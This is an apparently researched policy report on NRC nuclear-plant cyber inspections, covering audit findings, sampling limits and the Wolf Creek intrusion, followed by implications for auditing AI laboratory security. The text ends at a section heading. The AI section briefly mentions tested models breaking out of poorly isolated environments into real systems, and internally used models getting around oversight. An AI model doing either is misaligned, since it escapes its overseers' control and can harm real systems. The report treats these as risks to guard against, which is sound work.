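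In May 2025, Executive Order 14300 directed the NRC to revise its reactor oversight to reduce unnecessary burdens and better address credible risks. The agency began reviewing its inspection procedures to decide what it could drop, postpone or do with fewer people. From 1 July 2025, it conducted cyber inspections at the minimum level while the review was under way. The NRC Office of the Inspector General attributes the smaller teams and longer interval to the executive order.

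The NRC seems to have chosen the new interval and team size itself, and fairly late. In September 2025 it was still telling Congress about a third two-year cycle of cyber inspections. It issued the revised procedure on 24 March 2026, effective 1 January.

| | 2022–2025 | From 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Interval between inspections | Two years | Three years |
| Planned inspections a year | 27 | 19 |
| Team | Two inspectors, two contractors | Two inspectors, one contractor |
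| Inspector hours per visit | About 70 | About 70 |
| Hours with a performance test | About 42 | About 45 |
| Systems sampled | Those that had changed, or at least three | Three |
| Review of training, incident response and plan changes | One of the five parts | Optional |

Each visit still takes 70 hours, but the planned total across the fleet falls 30 percent, from 1,890 inspector hours a year to 1,330. The number of contractor places on inspection teams falls much further, from 54 a year to 19. The contractors were the teams' specialists in cyber attacks, the area where the NRC's own staff were weakest.

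Each team also has to review three years of changes in the time it previously had for two. This could matter a good deal for a plant that replaces several controllers between visits. But inspectors told the auditors that most licensees had not changed their programmes significantly since 2021. Fully reviewing a stable programme every two years may not have been the best use of a small group of inspectors.

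But a plant can become more vulnerable without changing anything, when researchers find new flaws in software it already uses. If there have been no design changes, the NRC now suggests that inspection teams consult the National Vulnerability Database, a public US catalogue of known flaws, to help them choose equipment to inspect. This is useful, but a licensee that handles a new flaw badly may now have an extra year before an inspector notices.

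#### Choosing the three systems

Since 2026 the NRC has told inspectors to choose one safety system, one important-to-safety system and one security system. For the first two, it recommends using the Birnbaum value, a rough estimate of how much the yearly chance of core damage would rise if a component failed. A value above one in a million counts as significant. For example, if losing a diesel generator's controller would raise the yearly chance of core damage by more than that, the generator would be a strong candidate for the sample.

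The NRC cannot calculate a similar value for security equipment such as a camera or an electronic gate, so inspectors consider the consequences of losing its function and what the licensee would have to do until that function is restored. For instance, a failed gate that needs a guard until someone repairs it may deserve more attention than one with an automatic backup.

The inspection's objective still covers emergency preparedness, but the sample need not include it. Teams may limit emergency preparedness and important-to-safety assets to 10 percent of the sample. That limit is hard to reconcile with choosing one of the three systems from the important-to-safety group, unless inspectors examine very few of that system's assets.

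The NRC's guidance also lets teams consider noncritical digital assets, which could help inspectors find devices wrongly left off the critical list. But teams may exclude these assets as low in consequence, and a team with one week to inspect three systems has an obvious reason to do so.

Inspectors no longer have to review the programme as a whole to complete the minimum sample. They can therefore finish an inspection without checking whether the plant has tested its incident response in the past year or trained its staff, unless they decide to add this after consulting their branch chief. The 2021 procedure had a separate part on how the licensee was correcting problems, which made up about a tenth of the sample. In 2026 the NRC made sampling corrective actions optional, though teams still review earlier violations when they plan a visit.

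### The Inspector General's 2026 audit

The Inspector General's auditors worked from May 2025 to February 2026, while the NRC was making these changes, and published their report on 4 June. They interviewed NRC managers, inspectors and contractors, sent licensees a voluntary survey, and analysed document requests, findings and working hours. They also followed an August 2025 inspection at Beaver Valley in Pennsylvania from planning to final report.

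The NRC Office of the Inspector General concluded that the programme was "fundamentally robust and adaptive". It called the programme robust because the NRC had qualified inspectors, efficient and effective processes, and enough resources. It called it adaptive because the NRC learned from past inspections, used people with current knowledge of cyber threats, consulted the industry and updated its advanced training. As in the earlier audits, the auditors did not test any plant's defences.

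They also found enough problems to make the word "robust" seem generous.

#### Disagreements about controls

Some licensees told the auditors that many findings resulted from unclear guidance and inspectors applying their own interpretations. Licensees have an interest in blaming the guidance, but the auditors also saw the problem at the inspection they observed. The inspectors and the licensee repeatedly discussed how to evaluate particular controls, and the inspectors evaluated them differently than the licensee had expected.

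The plan templates describe the security controls but give little detail on how thoroughly a licensee must implement each one. For example, if a plant checks a controller's software for unauthorised changes once a month, one inspector might consider this adequate while another expects an automatic alarm. The NRC has not issued further guidance to settle such questions. Licensees learn its position through unrecorded discussions at inspections and conferences.

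The Security Issues Forum is supposed to even out these differences. After the forum meets, the inspecting region may withdraw a finding or change its severity.

The inspection procedure does not explain this, so a licensee may hear one result at the end of the visit and a different one later without understanding why. The auditors did not say how many findings changed at the forum, or whether they usually became more or less serious. If many change, plants are getting more consistent results, but inspectors' initial judgements differ widely.

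Inspectors also wanted more examples of how colleagues had evaluated controls. The NRC had last updated its examples of minor issues in November 2023, before finishing the first two-year cycle. The screening test that took effect in May 2026 includes some worked examples for cyber issues, which may help.

#### Late and repetitive requests

The auditors examined 109 initial requests for information. Inspectors had sent 64 percent of them less than 120 days before the visit, and 46 percent gave the licensee less than the full 36 days to reply. Thirteen requests set a deadline of 20 days or less, and a few of these allowed as little as eight.

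Nine of the 11 licensees that answered the survey said the first request included unnecessary or redundant information. The sample is small, and licensees with complaints may have been more likely to respond. But NRC inspectors agreed that the agency already had some of what it asked for, such as the cybersecurity plans.

The auditors accepted that inspectors need to know they have the latest version of a document. They suggested that inspectors first check whether anything has changed since the previous request. If a plan has not been revised, the licensee could briefly confirm that instead of sending another copy.

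At Beaver Valley, the team sent its third request on a Wednesday instead of the usual Friday. Plant staff said they felt better prepared, and inspectors identified potential issues early. More notice also gives a licensee more time to tidy its records before inspectors see them, a drawback the auditors did not discuss.

#### Inexperienced inspectors

The NRC had 24 qualified cyber inspectors, averaging about three years' experience. Eight had less than a year, and some had more than six.

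To stay qualified, inspectors must attend a meeting every year and take part in at least one cyber inspection every three years. The new schedule will give them less practice. With two inspectors on each team, 27 inspections a year meant an average of about 2.3 for each qualified inspector, and 19 will mean about 1.6.

The NRC was also making little use of the training opportunities it had. Its contract for technical support included quarterly online sessions on subjects such as inspection techniques and digital forensics, but because of scheduling problems, the agency had not asked the contractor to develop them. The NRC invites about 80 people to each Security Issues Forum, where inspectors can learn from other teams' cases, but only four inspectors who did not have to attend came to the one for Beaver Valley.

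#### Missing hours and nine recommendations

The auditors found that eight inspectors had wrongly charged time spent on work related to cyber inspections to a code for safety oversight, which could make the NRC underestimate what the cyber programme costs. One inspection appeared to have taken only 14 hours, which the auditors attributed to an inspector charging 29 hours to the wrong code. Adding those hours brings the total to 43, still well below the usual 70, and the auditors did not explain the remaining gap. They found no case in which these errors had led the NRC to bill a licensee incorrectly.

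Four of the nine recommendations concern time codes. Two are for clearer guidance, one on controls and one on the Security Issues Forum. Two more are for regular refresher training, and one is for better information requests. The recommendation on controls includes methods for evaluating whether they are effective, which is the closest the auditors came to asking how well a plant could withstand an attack.

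None of the recommendations deals with the voluntary performance tests. In 2019 the auditors had criticised the inspections for focusing largely on compliance. In 2026 they called the current model "performance-based", although its most direct measures of performance are optional, and criticised it as redundant and time-consuming. They did not question the reduced schedule itself, and warned mainly that inspectors' knowledge could fade between visits.

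NRC managers made no formal comments on the report and waived the closing meeting with the auditors. The Inspector General asked them to explain within 30 days, by early July, what they had done or planned to do about each recommendation.

### What the findings show

The NRC's annual reports to Congress give the number of cyber findings for the first three years of routine inspections.

| Year | Cyber inspections | Cyber findings | Cyber findings per inspection | All security findings at plants | Of these, above very low significance |
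|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 26 | 53 | 2.0 | 126 | 5 |
| 2023 | 32 | 94 | 2.9 | 165 | 2 |
| 2024 | 27 | 56 | 2.1 | 121 | 2 |

Cybersecurity had more findings than any other security area in each year from 2022 to 2024. The NRC's report for 2022 counted "over 100" findings and violations from the inspections of 2018 to 2021, and inspectors recorded another 203 over the next three years. Routine inspections averaged about 2.4 findings each, close to the rates for 2020 and 2021, even though teams now spent one week on site instead of two.

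Almost all security findings at the plants were of very low significance. The public reports do not identify which areas of security the nine more serious findings involved, so some could have concerned cybersecurity.

The Inspector General's auditors counted 339 cyber performance deficiencies from January 2022 to September 2025. If they had counted only the findings in the annual reports, 136 of them would have to be from the first nine months of 2025. At the normal pace of about 20 inspections in nine months, that would be nearly seven findings per inspection, more than twice the highest rate of the previous three years.

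The auditors probably counted minor deficiencies too, which inspectors do not normally include in their reports. They may also have counted a finding more than once if it involved several controls. Either way, the annual totals appear to leave out many of the problems inspectors identify.

The deficiencies involved 73 different controls, about half of the 147 in the templates, so licensees were having trouble with much more than a few badly worded requirements. The auditors did not name the controls that caused the most problems.

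#### Why did findings fall?

The auditors wrote that the number of findings had decreased since January 2022, though "new issues continue to emerge at each site". But the annual reports show that findings rose sharply in 2023 before falling by 38 in 2024. About 15 of the 38 are due to fewer inspections, and the rest to fewer findings per inspection.

Better compliance is a plausible explanation, since licensees had corrected earlier problems and teams looking mainly for changes would have found less to criticise in stable programmes. But the plants do not appear to have improved between their first and second routine inspections. Inspections took place every two years, so most of the plants inspected in 2024 had probably last been inspected in 2022, and findings in those two years were almost the same, at 53 from 26 inspections and 56 from 27.

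The 2023 peak may simply reflect which plants were inspected that year. The fairest test would be to compare those plants' results in 2023 and 2025, when most of them were due for another inspection. A large drop would be better evidence of improvement than the fall from 2023 to 2024, because the plants inspected in 2024 were mostly different ones.

Inspectors may also have changed how they judged the same problems. The NRC updated its examples of minor issues in November 2023, just before the decline. It was also reviewing how it assessed security findings, partly so that its staff would screen them more consistently. If inspectors began treating more deficiencies as minor, the number of findings would have fallen even with no change at the plants.

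The NRC can also close an unclear issue of very low significance without deciding whether there was a violation. *Commissioner Crowell's Comments on SECY-24-0009* (Crowell, 2025) refers to "increased use" of this process across the agency but gives no figures and does not mention cybersecurity, so the effect on cyber findings is unknown.

The auditors reviewed the worksheets from the Security Issues Forum, so they had the data to test these explanations. The published report does not, however, compare the number of findings with the total number of deficiencies, including minor ones. A fall in both would point to better compliance, while a fall in findings alone would probably mean that the standard for a finding had changed.

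Minimum sampling began in July 2025, so it cannot explain the 2024 decline, and it affected only the last three of the 45 months that the auditors examined. But it could lower the figures for the second half of 2025, because teams that had aimed to cover four parts of the procedure could now stop at three.

The reduced schedule will have a larger effect on the number of findings from 2026. At the 2024 rate, 19 inspections a year would produce about 39 findings, 17 fewer than in 2024, even if the plants had not improved. Counting findings per inspection would correct for the longer interval between inspections, but not for the smaller teams, the narrower samples or the new test of what counts as minor.

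## What document review, interviews and walkdowns could verify

A low number of findings is reassuring only if inspectors would have noticed any remaining problems, and that depends on what they are checking. An inspector can open a cabinet to confirm that a device is inside, but has to judge from procedures, training records and interviews whether operators would recognise an attack that has never happened.

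| What the plant claims | What inspectors can establish | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The asset inventory is complete | Devices they come across in the plant are on the list | Digital parts inside other equipment, and rooms they did not visit |
| The one-way device is in place | The hardware, its direction and its cabling | Another route around it |
| Boundary rules match the plan | The settings agree with the approved design | An attack that uses permitted traffic |
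| Staff control portable media | Scan records match known maintenance jobs | Unrecorded connections, and malware the scanner does not recognise |
| Monitoring would detect an intrusion | The sensors run and somebody reviews the alerts | An intruder who looks like an employee |
| Staff would respond | People know their roles and have rehearsed them | Delay or confusion in a real attack |
| The plant would withstand the design basis threat | The planned defences are present | Whether an attacker could defeat them |

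### Equipment and settings

An inspector who picks devices from the licensee's inventory and finds them in the plant has shown that the listed devices exist. To test whether the inventory is complete, the inspector has to note every digital device in a room and then look each one up in the inventory. If five out of 50 are missing from it, the licensee has probably overlooked about 10 percent of the devices in rooms like that one.

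This works only for devices that a person can recognise as digital. A replacement gauge may look like the old analogue one but contain a processor and a data port. Lawson-Jenkins wanted licensees to identify such internal components, which may require the manufacturer's documentation. NRC's current inspection procedure, *Cybersecurity* (2026), directs inspectors to verify that the licensee has identified the assets it must protect, but they mostly do this by examining how it classified the equipment it knew about. Even so, the 33 identification violations in the first 24 milestone inspections show that ordinary methods can expose a poor inventory.

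Inspectors can verify the one-way device most confidently, and without relying on anyone's account. A typical data diode has a light source on the plant's side and a light sensor on the other, with nothing that could send a signal back. E&E News reported in 2017 that properly configured networks of this kind "effectively guarantee that outside hackers can't break in". That is nearly true of attacks through that connection, but an attacker can bypass the diode if a supplier has fitted a mobile modem for remote support elsewhere on the same network.

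Boundary rules are also fairly easy to check. The inspector can ask an engineer to display a firewall's current settings, which are better evidence than a printout prepared for the visit, and compare them with the approved design. But a match doesn't show that the design is secure. If the design lets a server in a lower security level request readings from a plant computer, an attacker who takes over the server may be able to send harmful requests through the same permitted channel.

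Judging a company by its own plan can also discourage it from writing a demanding one. Rebecca Slayton, a Cornell University researcher who studied the electricity grid's cybersecurity standards, told E&E News that auditors sometimes penalised companies for breaking their own policies, even when those policies went well beyond the standards. The NRC could create the same incentive because it can treat a failure to meet a self-imposed standard as a performance deficiency.

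### Portable media and infected updates

Inspectors can check the use of laptops and memory sticks by comparing records that different people made for different purposes, such as maintenance orders and scan logs. Some equipment also keeps its own history of connected devices, which is especially useful because the technician does not write it. Interviews can identify technicians who probably need training because they cannot explain what to do after a failed scan. They are weaker evidence of what technicians actually do, since someone who explains the procedure perfectly may still skip the scan when a repair is urgent.

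A scan can also fail when the technician does everything correctly. The Justice Department's *Indictment* (2021) accuses three officers of Russia's Federal Security Service (FSB) of a hacking campaign against energy companies. It alleges that in 2013 and 2014 the group hid malware called Havex in genuine software that customers downloaded from a maker of industrial control equipment. A version of the infected update turned up on a control device at a US power plant, though the department does not say what type of plant it was. The group used this and other methods to infect more than 17,000 devices worldwide.

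A nuclear plant technician could have downloaded such an update from the supplier's real website, scanned it and carried it across the air gap while fully complying with the plan. A one-way device would probably have stopped the attackers from sending further commands to the malware. But malware can contain all the instructions it needs, so isolation would not necessarily have prevented harm.

NRC inspectors check that supplier contracts contain security requirements and review how the licensee tests new equipment before installing it. A contract can require a supplier to protect its download server, but an inspector at the plant cannot tell whether the supplier has done so.

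### Behaviour under attack

Monitoring is harder to assess, because a system that raises no alerts may have missed an intruder. Inspectors can check that the sensors work, follow a past alert from the alarm to the person who handled it, and ask for the results of the random tests that licensees must run on their intrusion monitoring tools.

Such tests can produce a meaningful estimate of how often staff would detect an attack. If a licensee stages 20 harmless imitations of an attack at random times and its staff detect all 20, an inspector can be 95 percent confident that they would detect at least 86 percent of similar events. This estimate may not apply to an intruder who logs in with an employee's real password, because that intrusion may not be similar to the imitations.

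Inspectors can assess how a plant would respond to a cyberattack by asking staff what they would do and reading the results of past drills. The NRC suggests that they observe a drill if the licensee has one scheduled, and otherwise talk through a response with staff. Neither a drill nor a discussion shows how quickly people would act at night with incomplete information.

Staff also have to realise that something is wrong. The Justice Department's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns* describes a 2017 attack on a foreign refinery with malware called Triton. The attackers installed it on a safety system and designed it to make the equipment operate unsafely while appearing normal. Operators facing such an attack would have to doubt their instruments before they could respond. An inspector can confirm that operators have a procedure for checking readings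 independently. Trainers could test whether operators would use it by feeding them false readings in a control room simulator.

Good evidence for all these claims is still not evidence that the plant would withstand the design basis threat. A plant can have every safeguard in order and fail because the attacker uses a route that nobody considered. Because the defences are layered, a plant can also survive with a badly configured firewall if another barrier stops the attack.

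Inspectors mainly examine whether the plant follows its plan, and largely take the plan's adequacy from the NRC's earlier approval.

### How much a sample can show

Inspectors can examine only a small share of a plant's assets, so the value of a clean result depends on how many they choose and how they choose them.

Suppose that 5 percent of a plant's assets are defective, for example because they lack a required safeguard. An asset picked at random has a 95 percent chance of being sound, and the chance that *n* such assets are all sound is 0.95 multiplied by itself *n* times. To be 95 percent confident that fewer than 5 percent are defective, the inspector needs a sample large enough to bring this chance down to 5 percent or less:

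*n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.95) ≈ 58.4

The inspector therefore has to check 59 randomly chosen assets and find no defects. If the plant has only 1,000 assets, 57 are enough, because the inspector never picks the same one twice. If one asset is defective, the inspector needs a sample of 93 with no other defects to reach the same conclusion.

The calculation assumes that the inspector recognises every defect in the sample. An inspector who notices only half of them would have to check 119 assets and find no defects to reach the same conclusion. The result also applies only to the inventory the inspector samples from, not to devices missing from it.

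Even when a sample contains no defective assets, the plant may still have some that an attacker could exploit. At a plant with 1,000 assets, "fewer than 5 percent" could mean 49 defective ones. If only one is defective, a random sample of 59 has about a 6 percent chance of including it.

A thorough review of 59 assets would not fit into a routine inspection either. The 70 hours budgeted for the two NRC inspectors come to 71 minutes per asset. For an asset that needs all 147 controls, that is 29 seconds per control, even if the inspectors do nothing else.

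#### Three systems chosen by risk

NRC teams choose three systems based on how much harm the failure of each could cause, rather than sampling at random. The results show whether inspectors found defects in those systems, but they don't estimate what share of the plant's assets is defective, as a random sample would.

Finding three systems sound does not show that the plant's other systems are sound. Even if the team had chosen the three at random from a large number, it could conclude with 95 percent confidence only that fewer than about 63 percent of the plant's systems were defective. Checking many devices within each system would not help much, because the same engineers may have configured them all in the same way.

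Choosing assets by risk is still the better method when the aim is to prevent the worst accidents with limited time. Suppose that 30 of a plant's 1,000 assets could contribute directly to core damage. A random sample of 59 would include fewer than two of them on average, and would miss all 30 about one time in six. A team that selects by risk can start with those 30. It can also choose to examine a firewall or scanning station on which hundreds of assets depend, which a random sample would be no more likely to include than any other device.

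Random selection is better for comparing plants, measuring progress over several years, or finding neglect where nobody expects it. It is also harder to prepare for, because a licensee that knows the NRC's criteria can guess which systems inspectors are likely to choose and do its best work on those. An attacker may start from a less important device.

The NRC could combine the two methods. After choosing its three systems, a team could draw 59 other assets at random and check only a few facts about each, such as whether unused ports are blocked and whether the software version matches the record. At 15 minutes per asset, this would take about 15 hours, or a fifth of the inspectors' budgeted hours. The results would give the NRC a basis for statements about the whole plant, although they would not cover every control.

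### The comparison with mock armed attacks

For physical security, the NRC uses document review and walkdowns to prepare a test. In a force-on-force inspection, inspectors first read the site's procedures, count the defenders, study their positions and run tabletop drills on a model of the plant. They then work with active-duty members of US Special Operations Command to write attack scenarios aimed at possible weaknesses.

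A mock adversary force then tries to reach and simulate destroying enough safety equipment that its loss would damage the reactor core or spent fuel. The plant's guards try to stop the attackers. Electronic equipment stands in for weapons and explosives, and a separate guard force protects the site during the exercise. The NRC calls this the most realistic evaluation of a plant's protective strategy short of an actual attack.

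In 2025 the NRC completed 33 such exercises at nuclear plants and a fuel facility. It rated 30 effective, two ineffective and one marginal, which means that the guards prevented the loss of a complete target set but not of some equipment within it. Its 27 inspections of security training at plants that year produced no findings. These figures suggest why the NRC wants to watch guards defend a plant as well as read their training records. They do not show that the training inspectors missed anything, because the failed exercises may have been at other sites.

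The NRC can also rate an exercise indeterminate if something unusual distorted the result so much that the agency cannot judge the outcome. It gave two exercises this rating in 2022. Cyber inspections have no such rating, so a team that cannot tell whether the plant would detect an intruder may have no deficiency to report.

Force-on-force exercises also have limits. The guards know an exercise is coming, and the attackers have to follow safety rules. A failed exercise also doesn't necessarily lead to a serious finding. Eight exercises were ineffective between 2018 and 2025, and the NRC rated the findings from all of them green.

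After the 2026–2028 cycle, the NRC plans to observe a single physical security exercise run by the licensee instead of conducting its own exercises. Physical security testing would then be more like the cyber programme's performance test, although the cyber test is voluntary.

### Testing without disrupting the plant

There may be no harmless way to send a dangerous command to a working controller, whereas a mock attacker in a physical security exercise can carry a weapon that fires no bullets. Even a routine network scan may make an old controller freeze or restart, because the scanner tries many kinds of connection on each device and the controller was built to receive only a few familiar messages.

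In the refinery attack, the Triton malware caused a fault that made the safety system shut the refinery down twice. The attackers probably did not intend the shutdowns, because they had designed the malware to keep the equipment looking normal. They understood the safety system well enough to write malware for it, and even a test team with that much knowledge could trip a reactor by accident. A test that disabled a safety function without any visible sign would be worse, because operators might not find out until they needed that function.

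In 2019, the NRC Office of the Inspector General cited two alternatives from NIST SP 800-82, a US government guide to securing industrial control systems. These were laboratory or replica tests and passive monitoring, and the guide recommends combining them. A passive tool monitors traffic and reports anything abnormal without sending queries to the controllers.

A replica serves roughly the same purpose as the second guard force, because testers can attack it while the real equipment keeps running. However, a replica may differ from the plant in ways that affect the results, whereas guards in an exercise defend the real site.

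The most serious problem is that engineers build the replica from the plant's own documents. If the supplier's modem is missing from the drawings, it will probably be missing from the replica, so the testers cannot attack through it. The replica's controllers may also run different software from the plant's. The replica is also unlikely to reproduce staff habits, such as sharing a password or leaving a scanning station logged in.

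A replica can also give the wrong impression of an attack's consequences. According to the guide, testers cannot judge the effect of an attack from the digital equipment alone. A replica that leaves out a mechanical relief valve may exaggerate the harm, and one without a real pump may not show the damage from switching the pump on and off too quickly.

Licensees can reduce these errors. They could compare 59 randomly chosen devices in the plant with their copies in the replica. If all of them match, fewer than 5 percent of the devices on the list probably differ. Passive monitoring could reveal devices that are on the live network but missing from both the list and the replica, though it would not find equipment that sends no traffic or isn't connected to the network. During a refuelling shutdown, testers might examine some live systems more aggressively, if they avoid equipment still needed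 to cool the fuel.

### The intrusion at Wolf Creek

In May 2017, shortly before the NRC began inspecting full implementation, hackers broke into the business network of Wolf Creek Nuclear Operating Corporation, which runs a nuclear plant in Kansas. The charges against the three FSB officers cover this intrusion and the Havex campaign. A grand jury approved the indictment in August 2021, and the department made it public on 24 March 2022 (Fortune, 2022). The charges remain allegations, and according to Lincoln Daily News' *Russian agents charged with targeting U.S. nuclear plant, Saudi oil*, none of the defendants had been arrested at the time.

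The attackers had been interested in Wolf Creek for years. In December 2012, according to the Justice Department, they stole more than 10,000 usernames and passwords from the website of a consulting company that served nuclear operators. The users included people at Wolf Creek and the NRC. The group later broke into the network of a Michigan construction company and created email accounts there for fictitious employees.

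On 5 May 2017 the attackers used these accounts to email seven Wolf Creek employees within about five minutes. The emails appeared to come from an engineer looking for work and had a CV attached. When a recipient opened the attachment, the computer tried to fetch a file from the attackers' server. That request could send the attackers the employee's username and a scrambled version of the password, which they could try to crack.

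By 11 May the attackers were using one employee's account. Within minutes of entering, they stored a program that would let them run commands remotely. Over the next six days they logged in dozens of times and planted files that could collect a colleague's login details when that person opened a folder. From 18 to 29 May they used a second employee's account.

NRC inspectors would have had little reason to look at the weaknesses that made this possible. The Justice Department says that firewalls at the targeted companies blocked most of the group's malicious activity by stopping outgoing connections to the group's server. At Wolf Creek that protection was apparently missing or incomplete. But it was part of the business network, and the inspectors' job was to check critical digital assets. The NRC said in 2017 that the recent threat to nuclear companies was not related to the assets it regulated.

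The Justice Department says the compromised computers were not directly connected to industrial control equipment, and it does not allege that the attackers reached any such equipment at Wolf Creek. Britain's Foreign Office said the hackers had targeted the systems controlling the plant but "failed to have any negative impact". The two accounts are compatible if the group eventually wanted to reach the control systems but got no further than the business network. The emails were aimed at people who were likely to have access to control systems or data about them.

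The network separation therefore appears to have worked. The attackers had access for 18 days, stole more credentials and moved between accounts, but there is no public evidence that they reached the plant's systems. Inspectors had checked this separation at every plant between 2013 and 2015, so the case also supports the NRC's decision to make it an early priority.

But this did not fully test the barrier. The indictment describes no failed attempt to cross it, and the attackers may only have wanted a foothold for later. An intruder on the business network might also have prepared an attack by another route. For example, if a technician downloaded a supplier's update to an office computer, the intruder could have replaced the file before the technician copied it to a memory stick. No one has alleged that this happened at Wolf Creek, but a network can affect the plant's security in this way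 without being connected to a controller.

The group also targeted the NRC, emailing one of its accounts on 24 May. NEI's petition to narrow the cybersecurity rule was still pending when the intrusions became public. Senator Ed Markey asked the NRC whether it should widen the rule instead, E&E News reported.

### What the audits add

The Inspector General's audits also do not show whether plants could resist an attack, because the auditors evaluated how the NRC designed and conducted its inspections. If an inspection team carefully reviews a plant's documents but misses a modem, an auditor observing the team will probably miss it too.

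The auditors could have estimated how many defects inspectors overlook without attacking anything. Two teams could inspect the same systems separately and compare their results. Suppose the first team finds eight defects and the second finds six, including three of the first team's eight. This suggests that the second team finds about three-eighths of all defects, so the total is about 16. Together the teams found 11, so both missed about five. The estimate would be too low if some defects were hard for both teams to see, but even a rough figure would be more informative than a description of how the teams worked.

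### The case for the inspections

Defenders of the programme can reply that isolation is a plant's most important protection against remote attack, and that inspectors can verify it well. Many of the most sensitive systems were still analogue in 2017, so a hacker could not reprogram them. Marty Edwards, who had led a team of industrial control security specialists at the Department of Homeland Security, told E&E News that the nuclear industry's safety culture was much more rigorous than that of other sectors. The defenders' argument is strong for attacks from the internet, and what happened at Wolf Creek is consistent with it.

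Inspections also led to corrections. Licensees reconfigured their scanning stations after inspectors questioned them, and they had to fix the problems behind the 244 cyber findings that the NRC reported from 2022 to 2025. They also had to correct the minor deficiencies left out of that count, perhaps 95 or more, judging by the Inspector General's count of 339.

The latest results suggest plants may be improving. The NRC recorded 41 findings from 26 cyber inspections in 2025, compared with 94 from 32 in 2023, when it probably inspected most of the same plants. Findings per inspection fell from 2.9 to 1.6.

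Corrections at the plants probably explain some of the drop in findings, but the inspections also changed. From July 2025, teams examined only the minimum sample, and the NRC attributes that year's overall fall in security findings partly to its new approach to inspections. The NRC could have distinguished better protection from lighter inspection by repeating the same checks on a random sample of assets in both years.

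The defenders' argument is weakest for digital equipment that technicians have to update. Isolation cannot fully protect a controller if someone regularly carries new software across the air gap, and correcting a missed scan does not help if the scanner cannot recognise the infected update. A performance test would add the most for this equipment, provided it began with the supplier's file and included the technician's laptop and the scanning station.

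## What the record implies for auditing AI laboratory security

A nuclear plant mainly has to stop attackers from changing what its equipment does. An AI laboratory (a company that trains the most capable AI models) also has to stop them from copying its model weights, the numbers a model learns in training that determine its answers. Anyone with a copy can run the model on their own computers, without the laboratory's monitoring, and the laboratory cannot get the copy back.

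The laboratory also has to protect its training systems, because an intruder who alters the data or software could make a model behave badly in ways that are hard to detect later. It has to isolate its test environments too, because in some tests it instructs a model to break into simulated computers, and a gap in the isolation could let the model reach real ones. In 2026, laboratories wrongly believed that some test environments were isolated.

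A nuclear plant's data diode lets data out and blocks incoming commands, so it would not prevent the theft of a model's weights. A laboratory needs to limit outgoing data. If a model has one trillion weights of one byte each, a thief could send them out over a one-gigabit-per-second connection in a little over two hours. If the laboratory capped outgoing traffic at ten megabits per second, this would take more than nine days, which gives staff a fair chance of noticing. An auditor could test the cap by trying to exceed it. The cap would not stop an employee from carrying the weights out on a disk.

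### Choosing an adversary

The NRC tells plants which adversary they must withstand, but no regulator has done this for AI laboratories. The nearest counterpart is the set of five security levels in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo and colleagues at RAND, a US research organisation. Each level is defined by the attacker that a laboratory could probably stop.

| Level | Attacker | Approximate resources for one operation |
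|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional looking for opportunities | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicate or insider | Ten experienced people, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading cyber-capable institution, in a standard operation | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | One of the most capable institutions, in a top-priority operation | 1,000 experts, several years, up to $1 billion |

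The levels make a laboratory's claim to be secure testable. A laboratory that says it has reached SL3 should be able to withstand an attack by ten skilled people with several months and $1 million.

Each AI laboratory can choose which of RAND's security levels to aim for, because none is required. RAND also lists protective measures for the levels, so an auditor could confirm that a laboratory has the measures for SL3 without finding out whether they would stop the attackers that level is meant to stop. NRC inspectors face the same problem when they check a nuclear plant's security controls.

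### Outside checks as of December 2026

Most of the outside checks on laboratories are voluntary or have not started.

| Check | Does it cover the laboratory's own security? | Who checks | Access | What becomes public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, for unreleased weights | Private auditor hired by the developer | All materials reasonably necessary | Summary and redacted report |
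| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Possibly, through compliance with state law | Independent organisations and registered auditors | As the company agrees | A register of auditors |
| White House accord | It covers models that hack other systems, but does not mention theft of weights | Internal team and outside auditor | As the company agrees | Reports go to the board |
| European Commission requests | Yes, including theft and isolation | The Commission's AI Office | Written answers, possibly model evaluations later | The topics, but not the companies' names |
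| Embedded evaluators | Depends on the company's terms | Third parties working inside the company | Depends on the company's terms | Depends on the company's terms |

#### Illinois

Illinois was the first state to require independent audits of the companies that develop the most capable models, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The law, SB 315, requires audits of developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires each of them to publish and follow a safety framework from 1 January 2028. The framework must describe how the developer protects unreleased weights from theft or alteration by insiders and outsiders. "Unreleased" presumably includes the weights of a model that customers can use online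 but cannot download. The framework must also cover the risk that a model used internally gets around the company's oversight.

The developer must hire an auditor every year to check its compliance. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor can see all the material it reasonably needs, but the developer may require it to read documents on the premises and forbid it to take notes or copies. This protects secrets but makes it harder to re-examine the auditor's judgement later.

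The developer has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report. It may remove passages to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, and must explain its redactions as far as those concerns allow. The state also receives the redacted copy, but DLA Piper (2026) points out that no state body has an explicit right to the full report. Illinois could therefore fine a developer for violating the developer's own framework without having a clear right to read the passage that describes the violation.

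The developer also does not have to report every theft. The Illinois General Assembly defines unauthorised access to weights as a "critical safety incident" only if it results in death or bodily injury or meets one of the other definitions. A laboratory that discovered a theft before anyone had misused the model would probably not have to tell the state.

#### California

California's governor signed two bills in 2026 that help build a market for AI audits without requiring laboratories to be audited. SB 813, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets up a voluntary framework for "independent verification organizations", which must have appropriate expertise, according to the California State Senate. CIO Dive reports that these organisations can assess whether AI models comply with state law, and that AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency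 and integrity. The register may help a laboratory find a competent auditor, but a laboratory with poor security can decline to hire one.

#### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page accord. The companies agreed to monitor their models, have an internal team check the controls, work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and have a board committee receive the results. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes the commitments, including one to ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", which bears on the isolation of test environments. None of the four commitments mentions theft of model weights.

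The accord names no common auditor or single testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes. Trump described the approach as "self-policing", according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). A company could satisfy the accord by hiring either a demanding firm to attack its network or a lenient one to read its policies.

#### The European Commission's requests

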